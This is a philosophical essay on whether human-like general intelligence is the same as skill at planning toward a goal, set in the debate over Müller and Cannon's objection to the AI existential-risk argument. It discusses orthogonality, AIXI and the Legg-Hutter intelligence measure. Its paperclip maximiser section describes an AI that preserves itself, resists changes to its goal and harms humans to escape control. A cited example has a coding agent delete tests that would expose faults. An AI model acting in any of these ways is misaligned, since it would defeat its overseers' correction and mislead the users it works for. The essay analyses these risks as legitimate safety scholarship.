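# Is human-like general intelligence the same thing as skill at planning toward a goal?

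## What are the two notions of intelligence?

Writers on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) use the word "intelligence" in two ways. General intelligence is the broad, human-like cognitive ability that lets one person do research, hold a conversation, run a company and argue about politics. Instrumental intelligence is the ability to find effective means to whatever goal an agent has, through prediction, planning and search. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) use these labels in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* to object that a standard argument that AI poses a risk of human extinction requires general intelligence in one premise and instrumental intelligence in the other. Whether the objection succeeds depends on how much the two notions differ.

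### Human ability, scaled up

Good (1965) gave an early version of the general notion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", a phrase Müller and Cannon quote at the start of their paper. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought the designers of the first such machine would have to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both, and would probably model its internal workings on their own. He declined to guess what later machines would be like, because ultraintelligent machines would design them.

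The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom later made "superintelligence" the usual word. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) applied it to any intellect that greatly outperforms even the most gifted people in nearly all fields, and he counted social skills and wisdom among those fields as well as creativity in science. He excluded Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because it was clever in only one narrow domain, and even there it was not vastly better than the best players. He also excluded corporations and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are too loosely integrated to count as single intellects, and nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a shorter definition, which Müller and Cannon quote: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive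 performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

Both of Bostrom's definitions compare an intellect's performance with that of humans, without specifying how the intellect works. According to the 2003 paper, a superintelligence could run on a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and its motives need not resemble human ones. The 2014 definition also leaves open whether it would have conscious experiences. "Human-like" therefore describes the range of things the intellect can do.

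It is unclear exactly what that range includes. Humans can ask whether their goals are worth having, and Müller and Cannon expect any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance to be able to do so too. Neither of Bostrom's definitions mentions this ability. He came closest in the 2003 paper, where he wrote that a superintelligence would do ethics better than human thinkers, to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit. He also wrote that it would be better at judging which means best serve a given aim, but he left the choice of its original motivations to its designers.

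### Skill at finding means

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) used a narrower notion of intelligence, roughly "the capacity for instrumental reasoning", by which he meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He distinguished it from rationality because some philosophers use that word to include having sensible aims.

Bostrom borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no side on that and claimed only that the man need not be unintelligent, since he could plan flawlessly for the things he does care about. Bostrom had a practical reason for using the thin notion of intelligence, which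 is skill at planning toward a goal. Anyone who wants to predict what a machine will do needs to know how well it plans, and a system that fails every standard of wisdom or morality might still have great power over the world.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong argued that "intelligence" has too many connotations and that "efficiency" would be a better word, meaning the ability to solve problems effectively with limited knowledge and resources. He kept the established vocabulary but used "superintelligence" as a synonym for "superefficient algorithm". His only criterion is whether an agent can achieve its goals in general situations, regardless of what goes on inside it.

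An earlier draft with the same title, *General purpose intelligence*, shows how much word choice affects people's intuitions. It sounds plausible that all rational beings of human design would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all superefficient algorithms of human design would accomplish the same task. The draft also repeats an online commentator's question about how good at chess a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. The question is a fair warning against assuming that cleverness brings kindness. But the term "superefficient algorithm" has its own connotations, because it suggests something like a chess program, which lacks the breadth that Good and Bostrom built into their definitions.

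Armstrong's own definitions are broad. He says a human-level AI must match or beat an average human at any task, or at least any task that people can do over the internet. His examples include composing ironic limericks, shopping for Halloween costumes and debating the role of religion in politics. A superhuman AI must beat the best human at all or almost all tasks. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, whom Müller and Cannon quote, likewise define intelligence as an ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments".

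The instrumental notion need not be narrow, since an agent could be instrumentally intelligent across every domain that Bostrom had in mind. But unlike general intelligence as Müller and Cannon read it, instrumental intelligence doesn't require an agent to be able to examine its own goals, and much of the disagreement depends on that ability.

### The orthogonality thesis

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it serves a final goal. Dung's *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* gives money as an example of an instrumental goal, because people want it for the things they can buy with it. The draft of *General purpose intelligence* gives the example of a person with a gun to their head, who has the final goal of not getting shot and adopts whatever instrumental goals the gunman dictates, down to minute details. The threat changes what the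 person tries to do, but not how intelligent they are. Armstrong's informal test is that a system has a goal if it brings about similar outcomes from very different starting positions. For example, if an agent ends up making ice cream in any circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals.

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom formulated in 2012, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other, where each point is a possible agent. The highly intelligent agents on this graph would include some that want to promote human welfare, but also some that want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay or calculate the digits of pi forever.

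The words "in principle" restrict the thesis to what is logically possible, so it doesn't imply anything about how likely any pairing is. Bostrom added in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might still be hard in practice, even for people who knew how to build the intelligence part. Armstrong distinguishes more carefully between whether a highly intelligent agent with a given goal can exist in theory, whether humans could build one, and what particular teams will build in practice. He argues directly that such agents can exist in theory. He says his results make the thesis more likely for agents that humans could build, but don't prove it. He also warns designers that high intelligence is not enough to guarantee good goals.

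The words "more or less" allow for exceptions, and people disagree about how much these weaken the thesis. Bostrom mentioned three. A very unintelligent system may be unable to hold very complex goals. An agent may count as having a goal only if the goal is tied into its decisions, which takes processing power. And a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Müller and Cannon assume that the phrase covers paradoxes of this last kind and implies no ethical limits. Armstrong concedes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes it twenty years to check.

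The essay *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) compares Bostrom's paper with his book and notes that the book no longer calls the constraints "weak". It argues that the exceptions, strictly speaking, defeat the thesis, because lesser minds lack the memory and processing power for countless goals, and countless other goals undermine themselves. It accepts a more modest claim, that final goals can vary among possible intelligences far more than experience with humans and animals suggests.

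Armstrong's restricted version avoids much of this objection because it covers only highly intelligent agents, and lack of memory is mostly a problem for unintelligent ones. The worry about extinction is also about highly intelligent agents, so it still applies even if a simple machine cannot hold an elaborate goal. Self-undermining goals, which do not include counting sand, remain an exception.

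### Instrumental convergence and the paperclip maximiser

Bostrom argued that we could predict some of what a superintelligence would do even if final goals can vary this freely. His instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goals, because some things are useful for almost any purpose.

Bostrom's best-known example, the paperclip maximiser, already appears in the 2003 paper. It is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In his story, well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing its goal system, and it starts to turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

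The 2012 paper lists five kinds of convergent goal, and the paperclip maximiser has a reason to pursue each of them. It can make more paperclips if it continues to exist, so it has a reason to preserve itself. It is also more likely to make them if it still wants to, so it has a reason to prevent changes to its final goal (Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity). Cognitive enhancement would improve its decisions, better technology would yield more paperclips from the same inputs, and more resources would give it more inputs. It would have reasons to harm humans even if it didn't hate them, because they might try to stop it and their bodies consist of matter it could use.

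An agent with a modest goal may still have a reason to keep using resources. Bostrom imagined an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent has a reason to continue as long as it has no better use for the resources and loses nothing by using them.

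Bostrom was explicit that these reasons hold only under certain conditions. An agent may gain little from expanding if it has no easy way to gather and convert resources, or if its rivals have already claimed what is available. He also disliked the word "drives", which the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had used for similar tendencies, because it suggests an inner urge. He remarked that people have no drive to file their tax returns, though most have good instrumental reasons to do so.

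The paperclip maximiser combines the two notions of intelligence in one agent. To turn the Earth into factories against human resistance, it would need to outdo humans at engineering, strategy and probably persuasion, which is close to superintelligence in Bostrom's broad sense. But the story also requires that it never gives up paperclips after reflecting on whether they are worth making. Someone who thinks broad ability brings such reflection with it will doubt that the story is coherent, or at least that it is likely.

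### What "the same notion" could mean

Those doubts correspond to different things people might mean when they say that general and instrumental intelligence are, or are not, the same notion.

People who say the two notions are the same might mean that they have the same definition, as "bachelor" and "unmarried man" do. The evidence for that claim would be what authors wrote and whether one definition can be derived from the other by logic or mathematics, not the results of experiments. Bostrom's 2014 definition compares an intellect with humans across domains, while his 2012 explanation of "intelligence" mentions neither humans nor domains. A single formal definition might still capture both notions.

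Definitions that differ in meaning can also pick out the same things in every possible case. For example, any flat triangle with three equal sides must have three equal angles, and vice versa. General and instrumental intelligence might be inseparable in this way, so that no possible agent could plan superbly across all domains and yet be unable to reflect on its goals. Proofs, philosophical arguments and descriptions of imaginary agents can all help settle whether they are. One coherent description of an agent with one kind of intelligence and without the other would refute inseparability, even if nobody could ever build that agent. However, it is hard to tell whether a description is coherent or only sounds coherent. Parfit's man who ignores future Tuesdays is a weak candidate, because the story gives him a strange preference without making him unable to question it. Deep Blue shows that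 skilled search can exist without breadth, but not whether broad planning ability could exist without reflection.

Finally, the two abilities might merely be correlated, as height and weight are in people. Relevant evidence would include people's scores on tests of planning and of general ability, patients who lose one ability and keep the other, and AI systems that improve at one faster than at the other. A strong correlation in humans would not prove that the abilities are inseparable, because it might reflect how human brains develop and might not hold in machines. A well-documented case of one ability without the other would show that they can be separated. For forecasting what particular companies will build, how often the abilities occur together matters more than whether they can be separated. Armstrong makes a similar point about goals when he notes that real designers, with their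 specific methods and purposes, will probably aim for a narrow range of the goals an AI could have.

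## Why would a difference between the two notions break the argument for existential risk?

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the standard argument with two premises. The singularity claim is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The orthogonality thesis, in their short version, is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goals. Together these seem to imply that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity, with extinction as the extreme case.

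The case for the singularity claim is that AI of roughly human ability could improve itself or design better successors, and that people would struggle to control something more intelligent than they are. But losing control of an AI would do no harm if the AI treated people well, so the argument also needs the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon mention one exception, that an ethical superintelligence might conclude that humanity ought to end, but they think we should probably not call that a risk.

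They do not dispute either premise, and in fact think both are true under the right interpretation. Their objection is that the argument is invalid, meaning that the premises could be true and the conclusion false. An argument can fail in this way when a word changes its meaning partway through, which logicians call equivocation. A textbook example is that feathers are light, and what is light cannot be dark, so feathers cannot be dark. Müller and Cannon mark the change of meaning by attaching a "g" for general or an "i" for instrumental to each use of "intelligence". Written out in words, their version is:

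- **Singularity claim:** AI with superhuman *general* intelligence is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
- **Orthogonality thesis:** Any level of *instrumental* intelligence can go with any goals.
- **Conclusion:** AI that is superintelligent in both senses poses an existential risk.

There is good evidence that the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence. Dung, who defends the thesis, agrees that it presupposes this notion. An online essay, *the domain of orthogonality*, quotes a passage in which Bostrom allowed that objective moral facts might exist and might motivate any fully rational agent who understood them. He replied that the thesis could still be true, because an agent could be flawless at instrumental reasoning without being fully rational. But anyone who relies on this reply cannot use the thesis alone to show that a fully rational superintelligence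 might want paperclips.

### One notion for both premises

Müller and Cannon argue that using the same notion throughout would not fix the argument, because one of the premises would then be false, or at least unsupported, whichever notion is used.

Suppose that "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises. The orthogonality thesis is then hard to square with Müller and Cannon's expectation that a superintelligence could question its goals, as humans do. They conclude that the thesis would need "very substantial new arguments" to be credible. (Whether a superintelligence would actually change its goals is a further question.)

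If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence in both premises, Müller and Cannon grant that a superhuman planner is possible but doubt that it would escape human control. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go far better than any human, threatens nobody. It would have to consider things outside the game to become dangerous, and they suspect that whatever let it do that would also let it question its goal.

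They are fairly cautious. In the table summarizing their dilemma, they label the two problematic combinations "Inconsistent?". They conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument (a valid one with true premises) for existential risk from AI, but they add that they may have made a mistake or overlooked another argument.

Müller and Cannon also consider saving the general reading by assuming that no goal is better than any other, so that reflecting on goals could never discover anything. The orthogonality thesis would then hold for every kind of intelligence. They object that people who assumed this could call extinction a risk only by their own values, and could not even discuss with others whether it would be bad. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) called this objection "a pretty bad straw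 man". He is highly sceptical of objective moral truth and still debates ethical positions almost every day. His reply also makes the proposed repair look weaker. If people can debate ethics without believing in objective moral truth, they can also notice that two of their goals conflict and give one up, so reflection is still possible even if no goal is objectively best.

In an online discussion of the paper, Müller later gave a more formal version of the argument:

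1. If there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent AI system that is both out of human control and able to have any goals, then AI poses an existential risk.
2. There is a realistic prospect of such a system.
3. Therefore, AI poses an existential risk.

This version is clearly valid, so the only question is whether its premises are true. Müller doubted the second premise. He thought a system needs to look beyond its given task to be an existential threat, and that its goal could be anything only if it did not reflect on its goals. He was not sure that one system could meet both conditions.

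The formal version makes the flaw in the original easier to see. The standard argument requires a single AI that has terrible goals and that nobody can control, but the singularity claim and the orthogonality thesis could both be true of different systems. One company might build a harmless AI that nobody can control, while another builds an AI with terrible goals that its operators can easily switch off, and neither AI would threaten humanity.

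Both conditions are also stronger than they need to be. One harmful goal that a system might realistically have is enough to make it a risk, so it doesn't need to be able to have every possible goal. In the same discussion, Müller accepted that the argument might only require that superintelligent AI *could* be out of control, not that it definitely *would* be.

### If general intelligence includes planning skill

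A natural reply to the charge of equivocation is that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence. An agent that can do nearly everything humans can do, but better, can also plan better. If planners can have any goal, it seems to follow that generally intelligent agents can too.

Müller and Cannon find it plausible that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence. They say the argument for existential risk would still fail, because the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for the instrumental part. A toy world shows why this reasoning is valid.

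Imagine that agents differ in only three ways. They are good or bad at planning, they can or cannot reflect on their goals, and they want either paperclips or human welfare. Suppose that seven of the eight combinations are possible, but that no skilled planner that can reflect wants paperclips, because all such planners end up wanting human welfare. An agent counts as generally intelligent if it is skilled at planning and can reflect.

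| Kind of agent | Goals it can have | Does it escape if that takes planning and reflection? | Does it escape if that takes planning alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled planner, can reflect | Human welfare only | Yes | Yes |
| Skilled planner, cannot reflect | Paperclips or human welfare | No | Yes |
| Poor planner, can reflect | Paperclips or human welfare | No | No |
| Poor planner, cannot reflect | Paperclips or human welfare | No | No |

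In this world, any level of planning skill can go with any goal. A skilled planner can want paperclips, as long as it cannot reflect, and a poor planner can have either goal. Every generally intelligent agent is a skilled planner, but none of them wants paperclips. The orthogonality thesis is therefore true of instrumental intelligence, or planning skill, and false of general intelligence, even though general intelligence includes planning skill.

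An everyday case shows the mistake. Fast runners can be citizens of any country, and everyone on Kenya's Olympic running team is a fast runner, but the team's members must be Kenyan citizens. Something that is possible for a group may be impossible for some of its members if they have to meet an extra condition. In the toy world, that condition is being able to reflect.

The toy world shows only that the inference is invalid. It isn't evidence that reflection improves the goals of real agents, because we assumed that it does. The assumption also has to be very strict, because if one in a hundred skilled planners that can reflect still wanted paperclips, a generally intelligent agent might be dangerous. Müller and Cannon don't argue for a rule that strict, and they don't need one to show that the standard argument is incomplete. But anyone relying on a superintelligence to be good would need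 something close to it.

### What it takes to escape control

The last two columns of the table concern whether an agent needs reflection as well as planning skill to escape human control, which the premises leave open. If it needs both, every agent that escapes wants human welfare, and this world is safe. If planning skill is enough, skilled planners that cannot reflect also escape, and some of them want paperclips. This world is then dangerous, even though no generally intelligent agent in it wants paperclips.

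Both possibilities are compatible with the singularity claim as Müller and Cannon interpret it. The claim is that generally superintelligent AI would be out of control, and it leaves open whether other AI would be too. So they need a separate reason to think that a planner that never questions its goal would stay under control.

AlphaZero can't reflect on its goals, but it also can't write an email, break into a computer or run a factory, so its harmlessness could be due entirely to its narrowness. A better test of whether planning skill is dangerous without the ability to reflect on goals would be a system that plans well in many domains and never questions its final goal. Müller and Cannon suspect no such system could exist, because they think the ability to look beyond a task and the ability to question its goal are hard to separate.

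Other writers think a system could be dangerous without being generally superintelligent. Dung finds it plausible that an AI could overpower humanity if it were superior in some strategically important domains. In the toy world, the dangerous systems would then be among the skilled planners, whether or not they can reflect. According to *Defining dangerous AI* (2025), artificial general intelligence may be the wrong concept for identifying the most dangerous systems, because it ignores how an agent's abilities and strategies depend on the other agents around it. For example, a system might achieve little against alert competitors but have great influence over people who depend on it. The paper proposes "power-intelligence" instead, roughly an agent's capacity to exert influence across a range of similar environments that contain other agents. To be dangerous on this account, an AI must also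 be in a situation that might give it an incentive to harm others.

Influence over others seems closer to what escaping control requires than the ability to do everything humans do. An AI that cannot appreciate music might still be able to copy itself to computers its operators cannot reach. But influence may not be entirely separate from reflection. Müller and Cannon mention a significant concern that a superhuman planner would have to understand agents, their intentions and their ethical reflections on goals. That is plausible for a planner that has to persuade or outwit people. But understanding how other people think about their goals is different from questioning one's own, just as a con artist can predict what will trouble a victim's conscience without being troubled by it.

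Müller and Cannon expect that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly. They say this might be a catastrophic risk, a category that also includes disasters humanity survives, but that it would not come from general superintelligence or a singularity. They therefore agree with people who worry about unreflective planners that such systems could do great harm, but disagree with them about whether humans would lose control of the systems. Whether humans keep control matters a lot for whether anyone could stop the damage before it led to human extinction.

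### Is all intelligence instrumental?

Häggström denies that there are two notions to confuse. He divides Müller and Cannon's position into three claims. General intelligence includes cognitive skills that are not part of instrumental intelligence, those skills make an agent worse at achieving its goals, and this prevents the AI from turning the world into paperclips. (Müller and Cannon do not put the claim about being worse at achieving goals that way, but an agent that gives up a goal is of course less likely to achieve it.)

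Häggström disagrees that general intelligence includes anything beyond skill at planning toward a goal. He finds it hard to think of any aspect of intelligence that would not serve "one goal or another", and he thinks it makes sense to treat all intelligence as instrumental until someone produces a clear counterexample. He argues that even changing a final goal can be instrumental. If a more powerful AI offered a paperclip maximiser an enormous heap of paperclips in exchange for giving up its goal, the maximiser might accept because that would lead to more paperclips.

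He agrees that a superintelligence would have to exceed humans at ethical reasoning, among other things, and that it would be able to reflect on its final goals. But he counts these as further abilities that an agent can use to achieve its goals.

But serving *one goal or another* is different from serving the final goal that an agent already has. A woman whose parents brought her up to count grains of sand might begin to wonder whether this is worth doing. Her thinking may serve a goal, such as not wasting her life. If that is enough to make it instrumental, then Häggström is probably right that all intelligence is instrumental. But instrumental intelligence then includes the reflection Müller and Cannon had in mind, and it is no longer obvious that an agent with a lot of it could have just any final goal.

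The woman's final goal may always have been to avoid wasting her life, with counting sand only a means to it. But anyone's change of goal can be explained this way, so the explanation can't be evidence that final goals never change under reflection.

Alternatively, "instrumental" could mean serving a final goal that stays fixed. This sense best supports the orthogonality thesis, but it makes "all intelligence is instrumental" a substantial claim, because it requires that an agent can judge a change to its final goal only by how well the change would serve that same goal. Häggström argues for something like this, and he concedes "a bit of circularity" in part of his case, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. His first reply therefore avoids the charge of equivocation by calling all intelligence instrumental, but the orthogonality thesis still needs an argument about what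 reflection does to goals.

### How much of the dispute is about words?

According to *Verbal Disputes*, a dispute is merely verbal when the people in it care about some subject other than words, and nothing crucial to that subject depends on how they use the words. One way to test for this is to stop using the disputed word and see whether they still disagree.

Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, draws the boundary of intelligence differently from Müller and Cannon. For Chang, intelligence accepts a goal and optimises it, while "wisdom" questions whether the goal should be optimised at all. He proposes that engineers build wisdom into AI as a separate layer above the part that plans. Before the system acts, this layer would make explicit how far ahead it counts consequences, whose interests it counts, and which losses would be irreversible.

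A machine might plan brilliantly in every domain without ever evaluating whether its goal is worth pursuing. Chang would call it intelligent but unwise. Müller and Cannon would call it instrumentally intelligent, but not generally intelligent. They could agree about everything the machine does and would do, so this part of their disagreement is only about words.

However, they seem to disagree about whether such a machine is likely to exist. Müller and Cannon ask why an AI that can work out what is relevant to its task would fail to see that reflecting on its goals is relevant too. Chang considers a similar idea, which he calls the "intelligence-completeness thesis". It holds that wisdom is just what a sufficiently intelligent system already does, because considering the long term, other people and irreversible losses helps it achieve any goal. He rejects this and concludes that wisdom "must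 be installed, not deduced".

One of Chang's arguments is that intelligence doesn't imply wisdom, because if it did, the orthogonality thesis would be false, and the thesis is true. This won't persuade Müller and Cannon, who accept the thesis only for instrumental intelligence. Chang defines intelligence in the way that makes the thesis true, so he can't use the thesis to show that general intelligence, in their sense, doesn't imply wisdom.

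Chang also relies on examples of what he describes as intelligent behaviour without wisdom. A patient takes painkillers for a bad back and ignores the injury causing the pain. A coding agent told to clean up a repository (a project's collection of files) deletes the tests that would have revealed faults in the code. But both could equally be examples of bad planning. The patient presumably wants a healthy back, and painkillers are a poor way to get one. The agent's user presumably wanted code that works. Chang's appendix even includes the chess sacrifice, in which a player gives up a piece for a later advantage. Chess programs make such sacrifices without evaluating whether winning is worthwhile.

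These examples suggest that much of what Chang calls wisdom would be useful to a paperclip maximiser. It too should think about the distant future and avoid irreversible losses. Chang's distinction between intelligence and wisdom is most convincing on the question of whose interests should count for their own sake, which planning ability alone doesn't settle.

Chang's more empirical argument is that language models have become much more capable over three years, yet still flatter users and raise concerns about unsafe tool use. This is some evidence that capability doesn't automatically bring good judgement about goals. The evidence is hard to weigh because Chang himself says that training on human preferences often rewards agreement, so the flattery may come from that training. He presents no experiments of his own and admits that the boundary between intelligence and wisdom is not sharp.

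Even if everyone stopped using the word "intelligence", they would still disagree about whether a system could become capable enough to escape human control without also coming to question its final goal. If Chang is right, developers could build such a system by improving its planning and neglecting the layer that examines its goals. If Müller and Cannon's suspicion is correct, a planner that capable would be able to examine its goals whether or not its developers intended it to.

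## Can one mathematical measure of intelligence be both general and instrumental?

Müller and Cannon's objection would be much weaker if one precise definition of intelligence fitted both premises of the standard argument. The best-known candidate is Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Müller and Cannon classify this as instrumental intelligence, although it is also broad. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) distilled it from experts' definitions because they wanted a measure that could apply to humans, dogs, flies, robots and computer programs. They also expressed it as an equation, so readers can check exactly what it includes.

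### The formula

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The universal intelligence of an agent π, written Υ (upsilon), is a weighted sum of the agent's success in every environment μ that a computer could simulate. Simpler environments get larger weights.

An agent is any rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment is a rule for responding to actions with an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up on two coins and earns a reward for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change its guess.

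V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect from environment μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. This keeps V finite, and it means they don't have to choose how much an agent should discount later rewards.

K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it with a loop, while a long random string usually can't be printed by a program much shorter than itself. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit. Legg and Hutter chose this weight to build in Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They think IQ tests already rely on this principle. For example, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated polynomial also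 fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

The real sum has infinitely many terms, but three environments are enough to show how it works. Suppose a specialist earns a perfect score in the simplest environment and nothing in the other two, while a generalist earns 0.7 in all three.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0.7 |
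| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.7 |
| C | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 0.7 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.25** | **about 0.31** |

The generalist scores higher even though the specialist excels in the environment with the largest weight. It would do so with any uniform reward above about 0.57. A specialist that excelled only in environment C would score 0.0625. Deep Blue would also score low, because it can only play chess, which takes many bits to describe. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have brought the most reward after each observation.

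Planning also raises the score. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where an agent at the bottom can rest for a small immediate reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Although the rewards shrink over time, climbing and sliding earns about five times as much as resting for two steps. An agent that looks two steps ahead climbs, while one that looks only one step ahead usually rests.

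The measure therefore combines breadth with skill at finding ways to reach a goal, but it is less clear that it measures anything human-like. Legg and Hutter were unsure how well people would score, because much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the human senses. They thought a person might have no more universal intelligence than some learning algorithms.

### Reversing the rewards

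Suppose a chess environment starts rewarding losses instead of wins. An agent that learns from rewards will start playing to lose, and it may be as successful as before. Deep Blue would keep winning and get no reward. So a high score requires something like the flexibility that the orthogonality thesis describes, because the agent must be able to pursue whatever goal the rewards define.

The result is different if the environments stay the same and the agent seeks low rewards. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high. Replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns a perfect minimiser into a perfect maximiser without changing its skill. Yet the formula gives the perfect minimiser the lowest score, below that of an agent that acts at random.

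In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) allowed rewards from −1 to 1. They paired every environment with a mirror image that gives the opposite rewards, and every agent with a mirror image that treats rewards as punishments and vice versa. They proved that if each environment is exactly as complex as its mirror image, an agent's mirror image always gets the negative of the agent's score.

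The example shows this once each of A, B and C has a mirror image. Specifying whether an environment is the original or the mirror image takes one extra bit, so the weights become 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, and each applies to two environments. A generalist that earns 0.7 in all six environments still scores about 0.31. The generalist's mirror image earns −0.7 in all six and scores about −0.31. An agent that ignores rewards scores exactly zero, because it loses in the mirror image of each environment whatever it gains by luck in the original.

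Alexander and Hutter also consider dropping the minus sign, so that consistent failure counts as much as consistent success. They compare this to a true-or-false test, where getting every answer wrong is as hard as getting every answer right, so someone who does it may have meant to. They say this version fits Bostrom's orthogonality thesis better but regard both as valid, the original as a measure of performance and the new one as a measure of how consistently an agent can push rewards to either extreme.

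The original version makes the orthogonality thesis strictly false, because no agent whose final goal is to avoid reward can score highly. Dropping the minus sign solves the problem for that goal but not for many others. An agent that cared only about paperclips and ignored rewards would score zero on both versions, however well it planned. Expressing different goals in this framework requires changing what the rewards are for, as Armstrong does when he suggests pairing any measurable goal with a signal that rewards the agent for achieving it.

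### AIXI and AIXI-tl

*Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) had already described the ideal agent for such a measure. This agent is now usually called AIXI. Before each action, it considers every program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far, giving shorter programs more weight. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will also choose its later actions in the best way.

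For example, AIXI's experience might fit only two programs. A 2-bit program gives a reward of 1 for going left, and a 3-bit program gives 1 for going right. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/8, so AIXI treats the shorter program as twice as likely and goes left. If it gets no reward, it discards that program and goes right next time.

No agent can have a higher universal intelligence than AIXI. But Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built around AIXI's equations, so AIXI's top score isn't independent evidence that it is intelligent. They do cite proofs that AIXI eventually performs optimally in any environment where a general agent can do so.

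AIXI cannot run on any computer, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. Hutter therefore constructed a variant, AIXI-tl, with a limit t on computing time per action and a limit l on program length. According to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the idea is to run every program within both limits and pick the best output. Hutter argues that AIXI-tl is superior to any other agent within the same limits. But there are about 2^l programs, so each action takes about t × 2^l. If l were only 100 bits, roughly a dozen characters of text, and each program had one second, a single action would take about three trillion times the age of the universe.

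### Is AIXI-tl a counterexample?

In the online discussion of Müller and Cannon's paper, one commenter took them to claim that an agent whose intelligence extends to the whole world cannot keep a narrow goal, because reasoning about the goal would destabilise it. The commenter offered AIXI-tl as a counterexample because it is general and "unambiguously superintelligent", and has a simple mathematical description under which its goal cannot change.

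Another commenter replied that AIXI is not evidence that an agent can reason about its goals and keep them, because AIXI cannot reason about goals at all. Müller and Cannon make a similar point, agreeing with earlier writers that AIXI has no way to revise its reward function.

Whether the reply is right depends on what reasoning about goals involves. If an environment rewarded essays on ethics, AIXI should learn to write excellent ones. If its rewards depended on someone's changing ambitions, it should learn to predict those ambitions. But AIXI compares actions only by how much reward it expects from them, and it never considers whether reward is worth having. Adding an environment that rewards agents for revising their goals wouldn't help, because AIXI would only imitate revision to get the reward.

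If general intelligence only means being good at achieving goals in every domain, one formula measures both general and instrumental intelligence, and AIXI has as much of both as possible. If general intelligence includes the ability to question one's own final goal, AIXI has instrumental intelligence without general intelligence, so the two are different. Under either definition, superb planning across all domains doesn't logically require the ability to question one's goal. AIXI is better evidence for this than a story about a person with strange preferences, because a mathematical definition is much less likely to contain an unnoticed contradiction.

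A third commenter objected that a single counterexample refutes a claim about all agents but not a claim about what intelligent agents are usually like. I think this is the most important limit on the example. AIXI-tl never has to work out which facts are relevant to its task, because it can try every program. Any system that people build will need shortcuts, and we can't learn from AIXI-tl whether the best shortcuts would also lead a system to examine its goals.

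Armstrong tries to get from ideal agents to physically possible ones with a thought experiment. An agent like AIXI, with physically impossible resources, has some goal and tries to design a machine that could exist in our universe and would achieve that goal. If it succeeds, such a machine is possible. Anyone who says that no efficient machine could have the goal must therefore say that even this designer would fail, which Armstrong considers an extraordinarily strong claim.

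But the designer can only build a machine that is possible. If every efficient machine within our physical limits had to be able to question its goals, and always abandoned certain goals as a result, then even the most intelligent designer couldn't build an efficient machine that kept them. The thought experiment makes this limit hard to believe but doesn't rule it out. It also doesn't show how likely human engineers are to build a machine that keeps such goals.

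### Limits of the measure

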